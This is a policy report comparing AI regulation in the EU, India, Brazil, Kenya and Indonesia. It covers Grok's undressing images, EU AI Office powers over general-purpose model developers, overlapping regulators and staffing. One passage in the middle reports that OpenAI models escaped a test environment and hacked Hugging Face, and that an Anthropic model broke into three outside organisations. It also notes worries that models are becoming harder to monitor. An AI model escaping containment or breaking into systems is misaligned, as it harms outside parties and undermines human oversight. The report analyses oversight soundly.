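The EU already had a horizontal AI law, but its original bans did not cover using AI to undress people in photographs, and a ban on this took effect only on 2 December 2026.

If the ban had been in force in January, the Commission could have asked directly whether Grok's provider had taken reasonable steps to prevent such images. That is a simpler question than whether X had managed the risks of its whole platform properly. The ban also applies to a chatbot with no social network, which the Digital Services Act might not cover.

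But a clearer duty does not guarantee a faster decision. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of existing ones, and points out that there is little doubt that child sexual abuse images are illegal. More than ten months after the investigation opened, the Commission had not finished it. The Commission's AI Office would also enforce the new ban against a product like Grok, so the same institution would have to move faster than it has under the old law.

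The governments of India and Indonesia acted within days, so an AI law could hardly have made their first response quicker. A law might have prevented some of the harm by requiring tests before release, but that would depend on what legislators had included. The bans in Brazil's bill, for example, cover child sexual abuse material but do not mention sexual images of adults, so the women whose pictures Grok altered would have had to rely on other provisions.

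### Whether general law fills the gaps

Supporters of sectoral oversight reply that general data protection, consumer and platform law already covers harms like these. The Grok case largely supports them. None of the authorities that acted in these jurisdictions used an AI statute. *X’s Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement* (Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter, 2026) attributes the differences between countries to their national legal frameworks.

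General law can also carry real penalties. In August 2026 the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of 153.7 million reais on TikTok for mishandling children's data. Brazil's government can add duties by decree, as it did for providers of AI applications in Decree 12.976/2026. The ANPD is monitoring how companies prepare for these obligations. But Brazil was still pressing AI platforms over child abuse images in late November, according to O Tempo's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

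The reply is weaker for the INSS. Brazil's data protection law was in force throughout the period when automated refusals quadrupled, and the INSS's own auditors concluded that the agency had broken it. A right to request a review helps only claimants who know that software made the decision and understand why it went against them, and the INSS often failed to explain this.

In Telangana, general law gave families almost no help when they lost their cards. India had no data protection Act at the time, and consumer law protects buyers, not welfare applicants. The Act that Parliament passed in 2023 is only a partial remedy, because it lets the state process personal data for subsidies and benefits without consent in many cases. Families had to rely on the courts, which few people without enough to eat can afford.

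General law is least effective against the shared score, because the harm is less visible than that of Grok's images. An applicant refused a loan, a job and a flat has no reason to suspect a common cause. A data protection authority may have the legal power to investigate all three refusals, but it would first need some sign that they were connected.

To find that connection, an investigator would need either records about the same people from a lender, an employer and a landlord, or the results held by the company that sold all three the score. Going to the company would be much easier, if the law gives the investigator power over it and it keeps results from all its customers.

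## Reaching the developers of general-purpose models

Suppose a bank in Mumbai offers a chatbot that answers questions in Hindi about loans. The bank bought it from an Indian software company, which built it on a general-purpose model from a developer in California. The developer updates the model, and the chatbot starts telling borrowers that they can skip a payment without a penalty. The RBI can press the bank to switch the chatbot off. It cannot put the same pressure on the developer, which has no licence from the RBI, no contract with the bank and perhaps no office in India.

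The RBI might want to know what changed in the model, and might want the developer to fix the fault for every bank at once. Governments have five main ways to get such information or changes.

| Route | Information it yields | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing and vendor rules | Whatever the supplier agrees to disclose by contract | A licensed firm's use of the product |
| Duties on the developer | Technical documents, risk assessments, incident reports | Sale of the model, if the authority can enforce its order |
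| Platform and data protection law | Risk reports from large platforms; records on personal data | A feature, a use of personal data or a whole service |
| Public procurement | Whatever the tender requires | The government's own purchases |
| Testing by a safety institute | How the model behaves | Nothing, unless another body acts on the results |

### Going through the customers

In the chatbot case, the contractual audit rights in the RBI's draft guidance would bind the Indian software company, which can pass on to the bank only what the developer gave it. Small software companies usually have to accept a large developer's standard terms, and the developer would lose very little if one bank stopped using the chatbot.

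Regulators have more leverage when they act for a whole industry. Under a separate EU law on digital resilience, financial supervisors can designate technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on, then oversee those suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models. But this oversight mainly covers whether services are secure and available, not whether a chatbot gives borrowers correct answers.

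A government can also set conditions as a buyer. A ministry could require test results in local languages, notice before each model update, and the right to stay on the old version for a few months. Indonesia may soon have a lot of this leverage because its draft roadmap would have ministries adopt AI across the President's priority programmes. But the conditions apply only to suppliers that bid and do not cover a civil servant who drafts letters with a free chatbot.

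Platform law works best on products that the public uses directly, as the Grok case showed. In August 2026 the European Commission applied the stricter duties of the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT because it had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Those duties cover the ChatGPT service but would not cover the same model inside a bank's chatbot. Data protection law covers models in any product, but only where personal data are involved, and a chatbot's false statement about late payments may involve none.

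A safety institute needs no permission to test a model that it can buy or download. It could ask the model a thousand Hindi questions about loans before and after an update and measure how the answers changed. It could not see the training data or try versions that the developer has not released, so it might find a fault but not its cause.

Until recently, even the EU depended on developers' goodwill for deeper tests. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that European regulators could not get such access unless companies volunteered it. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In May, Commission officials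 planned to visit San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). India's AI Safety Institute would be in a weaker position than the EU because it has no power to demand anything.

### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act puts duties directly on any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Most developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, so that authorities have someone to contact. The duties come in two layers, set out in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*:

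- **All general-purpose models.** Developers document certain information and give it to authorities and to companies that build on the model. They adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.
- **Models with systemic risk.** Developers must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

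The Act presumes that a model belongs in the second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

If the chatbot's maker were selling in the EU, it could demand documentation on the model's abilities and limits from the model's developer. It could also report the developer to the AI Office through a channel reserved for companies that build on other firms' models. A company that sells only in India or Kenya probably has neither right.

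Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still obey the law, but can expect more questions about how it does so.

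Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that become steadily more intrusive:

1. **Information.** The Office can demand technical documents, test reports and other records.
2. **Evaluation.** If the records are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and demand access to the source code.
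3. **Measures.** It can order the developer to comply or reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets the same limit for developers that ignore a request, mislead the Commission or refuse access to a model. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph.

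The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice".

### How the AI Office has used its powers

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. So the Office can at least put questions to developers outside Europe.

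Most of the questions were about copyright. Developers of some of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The copyright questions followed a year in which developers had a duty to disclose information about their training data, but no authority could punish them for failing to do so. Many published only sketchy summaries, or none.

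Two incidents from the summer are a harder test of oversight. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November, the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

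On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced any fine or any order to withdraw a model.

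Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. The duties for models with systemic risk apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says it never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission may argue that a company failed to assess risks during its internal research. If that argument fails, a country that copied the EU's wording would leave unreleased models, including some of the most dangerous, outside those duties.

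The Office also has to judge whether the answers it gets are true. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

### Brazil's bill and Indonesia's drafts

The text that Brazil's Senate approved has a separate section on general-purpose and generative AI. It would require developers to make a preliminary assessment of a general-purpose system's risks. Before commercially releasing a system that poses systemic risk, they would also have to document their tests and the remaining risks, publish a summary of the training data and write usable instructions. These duties closely resemble the EU's.

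Under one provision, developers that let other companies build on their models through an online connection would have to cooperate with those companies for as long as they provide the service. This would be especially useful in the chatbot case, because a Brazilian software firm could ask for help after a harmful update even if the original documentation had been accurate.

The bill is weaker on enforcement. It has no counterpart to the AI Office, which has staff and powers specifically for overseeing models, and it bases fines on turnover in Brazil. If the cap of 50 million reais (less than €10 million) applies to large groups, even the maximum fine would hardly matter to a company of Alphabet's size.

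Indonesia's plans are less developed. Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*, reports that high-risk applications would need risk assessments from the design stage, disclosures about the model and labels on AI-generated content. Algorithms would have to be explainable and open to audit. The government also wants developers to consider Indonesia's social and cultural context.

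As officials described them in August, these duties depend mainly on how people use a system. A foreign developer whose model is used in an Indonesian hospital's software might have no duties to the hospital, and the software company would have to obtain the disclosures by contract. Officials have not explained what would happen if the developer refused. Indonesia's planned AI statute could fill this gap.

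### Whether a smaller market can enforce duties

Suppose a developer earns US$10 billion a year worldwide, including $50 million in one smaller country, and that country requires testing in local languages that costs $2 million.

| Penalty for refusing | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Fine of 2% of local turnover | $1 million |
| Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover | $300 million |
| Loss of the market for a year | $50 million |

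The local fine is cheaper than the tests, so a company that cared only about money would pay it. The worldwide fine equals six years of revenue in that country, so the developer might prefer to leave, and the regulator could collect only from property, bank accounts or customers' payments within its reach. Blocking the service is the most credible threat, because the developer would lose $50 million, far more than the tests would cost. But a block also cuts off every startup and hospital that relies on the model, so a government can seldom use it for a minor breach.

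Brazil has shown that a block can work. In August 2024 its Supreme Court suspended X, which had no legal representative in the country, and restored access in October after the company named one and paid 28.6 million reais in fines. Indonesia's block on Grok may have worked too. Both countries have very many internet users, so neither case proves that a country with far fewer could do the same.

Kenya's best precedent is Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's eyes in exchange for cryptocurrency. The government suspended it in 2023, and in 2025 the High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data. But Worldcoin needed staff and scanners in Kenya, whereas a developer can sell access to a model from abroad.

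Blocking a model does little if people can download it. The developer cannot recall copies already on Kenyan startups' computers, and often has no contract with the people using them. For these models, authorities have to act against the companies that build or use products based on them, much as a sector regulator would.

### Pressure from American companies and trade deals

Indonesia's ministry sent its two draft regulations to the State Secretariat in the first half of 2026. In June, Juwita (2026) reported in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* that American technology companies were pressing the government as the rules neared completion. The ministry also hoped the regulations would attract investment in skills and infrastructure, which gave companies that could provide it some bargaining power.

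The US Chamber of Commerce had made its case publicly a month earlier, after leading a business mission to Southeast Asia. Torres and Llewellyn (2026), who work for the Chamber, linked Indonesia's AI rules to its bid to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They called AI policy "one of the most visible tests" of the country's commitment to open markets and good regulation. They warned against "prescriptive mandates that stifle innovation" and wanted continued dialogue with industry.

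The Chamber did not oppose regulation. Torres and Llewellyn welcomed a unified framework in place of scattered general laws, and wanted sector regulators to avoid making conflicting demands. They also wanted oversight based on intended use. An Indonesian hospital or software company usually chooses the use, so most duties would fall on it and few on the foreign developer. But Torres and Llewellyn also wanted rules to focus on capability, which could justify duties for developers of the most powerful models.

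It is hard to tell how much the pressure achieved. In August the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, also argued for risk-based rules and said that "one-size-fits-all regulation crushes innovation for low-risk AI", as Kurniawan reports. But Indonesian officials have their own reasons for this view, including wanting to build a domestic AI industry.

Trade commitments can narrow a government's options before it writes any AI law. In a joint statement with the United States in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to address barriers to digital trade and to recognise the United States as having adequate data protection, so that personal data could move there. These commitments make it harder for Indonesia to require developers to keep Indonesians' data in the country, and American negotiators could call a new disclosure duty a trade barrier. The commitments do not forbid Indonesia to test models or demand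 documents.

India accepted a more specific limit in its 2025 trade agreement with the United Kingdom. Neither government may generally demand a company's source code as a condition of selling software, but regulators can still seek it for particular investigations. This would probably allow an Indian AI law to copy the AI Office's power to inspect code in an investigation, but a rule requiring every British developer to hand over its code before launch would be hard to defend.

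The EU faces similar pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The EU can use the size of its market as leverage, but Kenya or Indonesia would have much more to lose from a trade dispute over one model.

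### Relying on Europe or acting alone

One reply is that smaller states should let the EU do the expensive work. Training a separate model for each country makes little sense, so when the AI Office requires a developer to fix a dangerous ability, users in Nairobi will often get the safer version too. Christoph adds that regulators elsewhere could build on information from EU enforcement, if it is useful and portable. Governments can also share the cost of testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes Kenya.

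This would work best for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as help with cyberattacks. Even then, the Commission can withdraw a model only from the EU market, and a developer could apply a safeguard only to European users. Much of what developers tell the AI Office is also confidential, so an Indian regulator could not get it just by asking.

The counterargument is that local languages and uses produce failures that European officials have no reason to look for. In 2025, members of the testing network tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Newer models may do better, but someone has to test them. A European test for discrimination could also easily omit caste, which affects jobs, loans and marriages in India.

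The EU's extra duties also concern large-scale harm. If a model answering in Swahili gave Kenyan farmers the wrong pesticide dose, it could ruin many harvests, but the harm would still be far smaller than the systemic risks that the AI Office was set up to monitor.

This second reply is persuasive, but it does not require every country to build its own AI Office. To deal with the loan chatbot, India would need a contact at the developer, warning of important updates, the documents already prepared for the EU, and a body that can test the model in Hindi. It would not need source code or a fine on worldwide turnover. The developer's duties would cost it little compared with losing the Indian market, so they would be easier to enforce than a full copy of the EU's rules.

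## Overlapping duties and how regulators are coordinated

Suppose a bank buys a scoring model from a vendor and uses it to decide small loans without a loan officer. The bank refuses a loan to a self-employed driver, who complains that the model got her income wrong. Her complaint concerns lending and personal data, and perhaps discrimination, so several authorities may have jurisdiction over it. This overlap becomes a problem if they make incompatible demands on the bank, or if each leaves the complaint to another.

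### One refused loan in five jurisdictions

The table covers only law in force in December 2026.

| | Who can take up the complaint | Can she demand human review? | Who can stop the model | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | RBI and its ombudsman; consumer commissions | No | RBI | RBI penalties for breaking binding rules |
| European Union | Financial supervisor; data protection authority; equality body | Yes | Financial supervisor; data protection authority | Data protection: €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; separate banking penalties |
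| Brazil | Central Bank; ANPD; consumer agencies | A review, but not necessarily by a person | Central Bank; ANPD | Data protection: 2% of Brazilian turnover, up to 50 million reais per violation; separate banking and consumer penalties |
| Kenya | Central Bank; data protection commissioner | Yes | Central Bank; data protection commissioner | Data protection: 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower; separate banking penalties |
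| Indonesia | Financial regulator (OJK); communications ministry | She can object to the decision | OJK | Data protection: 2% of annual revenue; separate banking penalties |

The driver's position is weakest in India. RBI conduct rules require banks to explain in writing the main reasons for refusing a loan, but a bank might answer only that her score was low. The RBI's ombudsman generally does not review lenders' commercial decisions. India's data protection Act, which is still taking effect in stages, lets people correct their data but gives them no right against automated decisions. The RBI advises the bank to keep records of the model's testing and risk tier but does not require it to. An Indian bank therefore faces little overlap, mainly because it has few binding duties in this area.

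The EU has the most layers of rules. Its data protection law already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A vendor that calculates scores for the bank may therefore have its own duties to the driver. Under EU consumer credit rules that countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, she can also ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

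The bank must already assess the risks to personal data. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will also require it to assess effects on fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows the bank to copy or cite the relevant parts of its data protection assessment in the new one, and the AI Office will supply a questionnaire.

The financial supervisor will normally enforce the AI Act's duties for credit scoring, so the bank will not have to deal with a new authority. But it could be fined under both laws. For a bank with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be €40 million under data protection law and €30 million under the AI Act. A combined €70 million is unlikely, because authorities setting an AI Act fine must consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct.

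Brazil's data protection law expressly covers automated decisions about a person's credit profile. A bank must explain its criteria on request, and if it withholds them as a trade secret, the national data protection authority (ANPD) can audit the model for discrimination. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement that a person review such decisions, so a bank could conduct the review by running the application through software again. The law leaves penalties under consumer and banking law in place, so a bank can face those as well as a fine from the ANPD.

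Under Brazil's Bill 2338, a loan applicant could demand human review of a bank's decision if the AI model behind it counted as high-risk. The Senate's list of high-risk uses covers access to essential services, so the Central Bank, which would supervise the bank's AI, might first have to decide whether an ordinary loan is an essential service.

Kenya's existing law gives the driver one of the clearest remedies. If a machine alone made the decision, the bank must tell her so in writing. She can then ask the bank to reconsider, or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. Senator Nyamu's bill would add a second assessment to the one that data protection law already requires. It would also add another enforcer and criminal penalties.

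In all four jurisdictions with special rules on automated decisions, how far the rules apply depends largely on the word "solely" or its equivalent. A bank may avoid at least some of these rules if a loan officer genuinely makes the decision, using the score as one input. It should not be able to avoid them by having an officer approve every result without reading it, but the applicant would find it hard to prove that this had happened.

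### Indonesia's guidance for banks

Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, launched its AI guidance for banks, *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banking*, on 29 April 2025. In the foreword, OJK's head of banking supervision, Dian Ediana Rae, hopes that banks will use it as a "minimum reference". The guidance borrows the EU's risk classes and gives credit assessment as an example of high-risk AI. But it describes the harm from an inaccurate credit model as the bank's own financial loss and does not mention applicants who are wrongly refused.

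The guidance also reproduces the EU's steps for providers, including a European safety mark and registration in an EU database. These steps have no legal force for a bank that lends only in Indonesia. Its advice on management is more useful. Directors should understand the bank's high-risk systems and the data used to train them, decide how much risk to accept and make sure staff report incidents to them. An AI committee, which can be part of the existing IT committee, should identify where people need to review the results. The bank would therefore choose which decisions people review, whereas in Kenya the applicant can request a review.

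Duties can overlap even when they come from a single regulator. PwC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance for Indonesian Banking Industry* (2025) lists the other texts that banks should consult, including the financial sector law, the data protection law and OJK rules on subjects such as digital services, cybersecurity and consumer protection. For audits alone, it lists four OJK texts and four outside frameworks.

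OJK may also regulate the vendor directly. ARMA's *OJK Sets Regulatory Framework for Alternative Credit Scoring* describes rules for companies that use alternative data to score people with little or no access to banks. These companies previously operated in OJK's sandbox without specific regulations. If the driver's score came from one of them, OJK could examine both the bank and the vendor.

It is less clear who would handle the data protection side of her complaint. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia’s PDP Law Updates* explains that Indonesia still needs a presidential regulation to establish its data protection authority, and that the regulation was in draft. The communications ministry handles data protection in the meantime.

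The planned regulation on AI ethics could add more duties. According to Mondaq, the January 2026 draft would cover sector businesses, data providers, AI developers, system providers and system operators. In this example, it could apply to the bank, the vendor and whoever sold the vendor its data. *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* (Kuniawan, 2026) reports that experts broadly welcomed the framework but warned that requirements overlap and that it is unresolved who has the authority to enforce them.

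The ministry announced on 27 July that it had finished drafting the rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*. But Antara News reported at the end of October that the government was still working on them. A bank could receive different instructions from OJK and the ministry unless the final text names an enforcer for each sector.

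### How the EU handles overlap with product law

The EU has addressed overlap in more detail than the other four, but mostly for physical products. A toy or medical device that contains high-risk AI must satisfy both its product law and the AI Act. The conformity assessment under the product law also covers the AI Act's requirements, so the maker goes through only one.

Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery such as factory robots. The Commission must instead add requirements to machinery law that provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

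For other products, including medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can limit individual AI Act duties if product law gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027 and cannot reduce the overall level of protection. High-risk systems that meet certain conditions under the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

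These methods spare companies some duplicate work, but officials have to compare two laws duty by duty. Moving requirements into separate product laws could also weaken the common minimum that the AI Act was meant to create, if legislators later amend those laws in different ways. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 members voting for the amendments, 57 voting against and 174 abstaining.

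Banks get much less relief. The Commission's new power to limit duties covers AI in regulated products, but not the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. But the Authority found that the Act makes no allowance for banks' existing duties on human oversight, data governance and cybersecurity, although some of these are extensive. A bank can therefore comply with both sets of rules, but may have to prove the same thing separately under each.

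### Ways to settle a conflict

Suppose the central bank wants the lender to keep the driver's application for seven years so that examiners can test the model, and the data protection authority wants it deleted after one. The bank cannot obey both. Governments have several tools for settling such a conflict:

| Tool | Example | Effect on the driver's file | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on which law prevails | EU machinery law; Brazil's data protection law | The statute decides whose period applies | Legislators have to foresee the conflict |
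| Coordinator with legal powers | European Commission, in some disputes between national authorities | The coordinator sets one period | Regulators lose some independence |
| Advisory group | India's AIGEG | The group can recommend a period | Regulators can ignore it |
| Delegation | Kenya's AI bill | One regulator lets the other set the period for banks | The first regulator may refuse to delegate, or attach conditions |
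| Formal agreement | ANPD and Brazil's consumer secretariat | The regulators agree on a period in advance | It does not help if they cannot agree |

Brazil's data protection law gives the ANPD's powers precedence over those of other public bodies on personal data, but the Central Bank could argue that how long a bank keeps test records is a question of financial safety. A precedence rule works best when officials can easily tell which subject a dispute belongs to. The EU could move machinery more easily because a factory robot is a recognisable product with its own law.

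A coordinator can settle disputes that legislators did not foresee. Under the EU's AI Act, if one country's authority restricts a system and another country's authority objects, the European Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. But giving a government ministry this power over a central bank would be much more controversial, because ministers have reasons to want easier lending before an election.

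India's AIGEG has no such power and does not include the RBI, so it would be poorly placed even to mediate. Kenya's delegation clause could have prevented the conflict by giving the Central Bank the AI commissioner's powers over banks, but it would not have transferred the data protection commissioner's powers.

Formal agreements are the easiest option for a government without an AI law. The ANPD and the consumer secretariat signed a cooperation agreement in 2021, and both took part in the joint action against Grok. A central bank and a data protection authority could similarly publish a retention period that both would accept. Banks would then know which period to follow before the driver complained. If the regulators could not agree, someone would still have to decide.

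### What the UK's forum has achieved

The UK offers the best record of voluntary coordination. Its Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed in 2020, brings together the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial services, but cannot bind them. From April 2024 it ran a year-long pilot, the AI and Digital Hub, which gave free informal advice to companies whose products fell under at least two of these regulators.

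DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the Hub received 30 applications, gave full answers to nine companies and partly helped another 11. The Hub aimed to answer within eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days.

Answers were delayed partly because every regulator involved had to approve them. The four regulators had different procedures and views of how much risk to take when giving advice. They were also still writing some of the relevant guidance, and some applicants did not know which questions to ask. Each answer had a lead regulator, and directors from all four met fortnightly to resolve problems. The regulators became more willing to share early drafts as the pilot went on, which helped speed up the answers. The DRCF still described fully cohesive answers as an ambition "yet to be realised".

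The pilot cost £1,269,248, or about £63,000 for each company it helped. That average includes set-up and marketing costs, and would probably be lower in a larger service. It also does not count companies that learned from the eight published case studies. But the advice was not binding, and the total does not include the companies' own compliance work.

Companies told independent evaluators that the advice saved them time and money. One said it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing which rules applied, and another made the UK a priority market. Only a small group of companies gave these accounts, all of which had sought help, and the evaluation could not show what they would have done without it. The regulators also reported working more closely together, which may matter more in the long run than 20 answers to companies.

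In September 2025, the government gave the DRCF £800,000 for a "one-stop-shop" library of digital regulation, according to DRCF's *News & Events*. The forum has since started a new version of the Hub organised by theme, according to its *Annual Reports*. A library could help the bank find its duties, but the bank still would not know how long to keep the driver's file if two regulators disagreed.

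### Whether overlap deters investment

Industry groups argue that overlapping demands raise costs and make rules unpredictable, so companies invest elsewhere. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, wants Indonesia's regulators to avoid conflicting requirements. The argument is plausible, especially for a small vendor that must answer questions from several authorities before selling to its first bank.

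Measured costs are hard to find because the EU's high-risk duties have not started. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000–7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system and verification another €3,000–7,500, together 5–9% of the system's price. The Commission also estimated that human oversight would cost the company using the system €5,000–8,000 a year. A supporting study estimated that a provider with no quality management system might need €193,000–330,000 to set one up. Most banks already have such systems, but the expense might put a startup with a single product out of business.

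These figures are forecasts based on an early draft, and they estimate the cost of the whole AI Act, not just the cost of overlap. Suppose the bank needs 100 hours for a data protection assessment and 80 for an AI assessment, and 50 hours of each cover the same material. Doing the two separately takes 180 hours, but reusing the shared part, as the July amendments allow, reduces the total to 130. The overlap therefore adds 50 hours, while the other 30 hours of AI work go to checks that data protection law does not require.

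In the amending regulation, EU legislators acknowledged that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and blamed late preparations, which had also led them to postpone the high-risk duties. This supports companies' complaints about uncertainty but suggests that much of the extra burden came from delay. A single AI regulator with unfinished rules could have caused much of the same trouble.

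The claim about investment is weaker still. None of these figures shows that a company cancelled or moved a project because of overlapping AI rules. One company made the UK a priority market after getting the Hub's advice, which suggests that clear answers can influence investment, but one case cannot show how large the effect is. Brazilian lenders already answer to the Central Bank, the ANPD and consumer agencies, yet the digital bank Nubank has gained tens of millions of customers there. Nubank might have grown faster under simpler rules, but overlap did not prevent a large financial technology industry from developing.

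### What a second regulator can catch

A Finnish case shows why some overlap is worth having. In 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man with no record of missed payments who wanted to buy building materials online. The company had scored him using statistics about people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal found discrimination and ordered the company to stop or face a €100,000 fine.

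A year later, the data protection ombudsman examined the model for different reasons, found different faults, and ordered Svea to correct how it assessed creditworthiness and what it told applicants. A banking supervisor might have found nothing wrong with the same model, because a score can predict losses accurately across a bank's portfolio and still discriminate against individual applicants.

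A second regulator adds less if it relies on the same evidence as the first. Suppose each of two regulators finds 40% of faulty models. If they test independently, together they find 64%. If both read only the vendor's test report, they may still find only 40%, and the bank has gone through two reviews. So regulators can save companies the most work, at the least risk, by sharing documents and using a single complaint form. They should be more careful about sharing conclusions. In the driver's case, the bank could submit one file to both regulators. The central bank would use it to check whether the model predicts repayment, and the data protection authority would check whether the bank had recorded her income correctly.

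## Staff, budgets and skills

A second regulator can catch a faulty credit model only if it employs someone who knows how to test one. Such people are scarce, and supporters of sector-by-sector and horizontal oversight both cite the shortage as an argument for their approach.

### Why the shortage supports both sides

Suppose a government can hire 15 people who know how to test an AI system for bias. If it divides them among six regulators, each gets two or three. A regulator then loses a third or half of its expertise when one person resigns, and several teams may test the same vendor's product without knowing about each other. Supporters of a horizontal law would put all 15 in one body, where they could share tools and check each other's work.

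Supporters of sectoral oversight point to the cost of a new AI agency, which needs a director, lawyers, accountants and an office before it can start inspections. It would probably also recruit from the existing regulators, taking away the few specialists they have.

The arguments for pooling staff and for keeping them in sector regulators concern different skills. Almost every regulator lacks software testers, so it makes sense to pool them. The central bank already employs people who know how banks lend, which is a reason to leave the inspection of credit models there.

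Sector regulators may also have more money. The Reserve Bank of India earns its own income and pays the government a surplus, so it can hire AI specialists without waiting for a grant. But employers and schools have no regulator with an income of its own, so relying on sector regulators gives the best-staffed oversight to sectors that were already well supervised.

### How much there is to inspect

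Surveys of financial firms give a rough idea of supervisors' workload. The RBI's 2025 FREE-AI report drew on a survey of 612 banks and other supervised firms, of which 127, or about 21%, were using or developing AI. In the same year, the Central Bank of Kenya found that about half of the institutions that answered its survey had adopted AI, most often to score credit risk. The two samples include different kinds of lender, so they do not prove that Kenyan finance uses more AI than Indian finance.

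Suppose that each of the 127 Indian firms has one model worth inspecting, and that each inspection takes two examiners a month. Inspecting them all would take 254 person-months, or a year for about 23 people if each spent 11 months on inspections. A team of eight would need almost three years, by which time many of the models would have changed. A regulator with a small team therefore has to choose which models to inspect and rely on firms' own tests for the rest.

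### The bodies that would do the work

| Body | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) | 157 officials; R$15.6 million (about US$3 million) for running costs | Staff in 2025; budget for 2026 |
| Kenya's data protection office | Plan estimated to cost Sh12.64 billion (about US$98 million) | 2025–2029 |
| India's Data Protection Board | Five posts advertised; ₹10 crore (about US$1 million) | May 2026; budget for 2026–27 |
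| India's AI Safety Institute | Network of existing institutions; part of a ₹20.46 crore programme (about US$2 million) | Five years from 2024 |
| Indonesia's data protection authority | Not yet set up | September 2026 |
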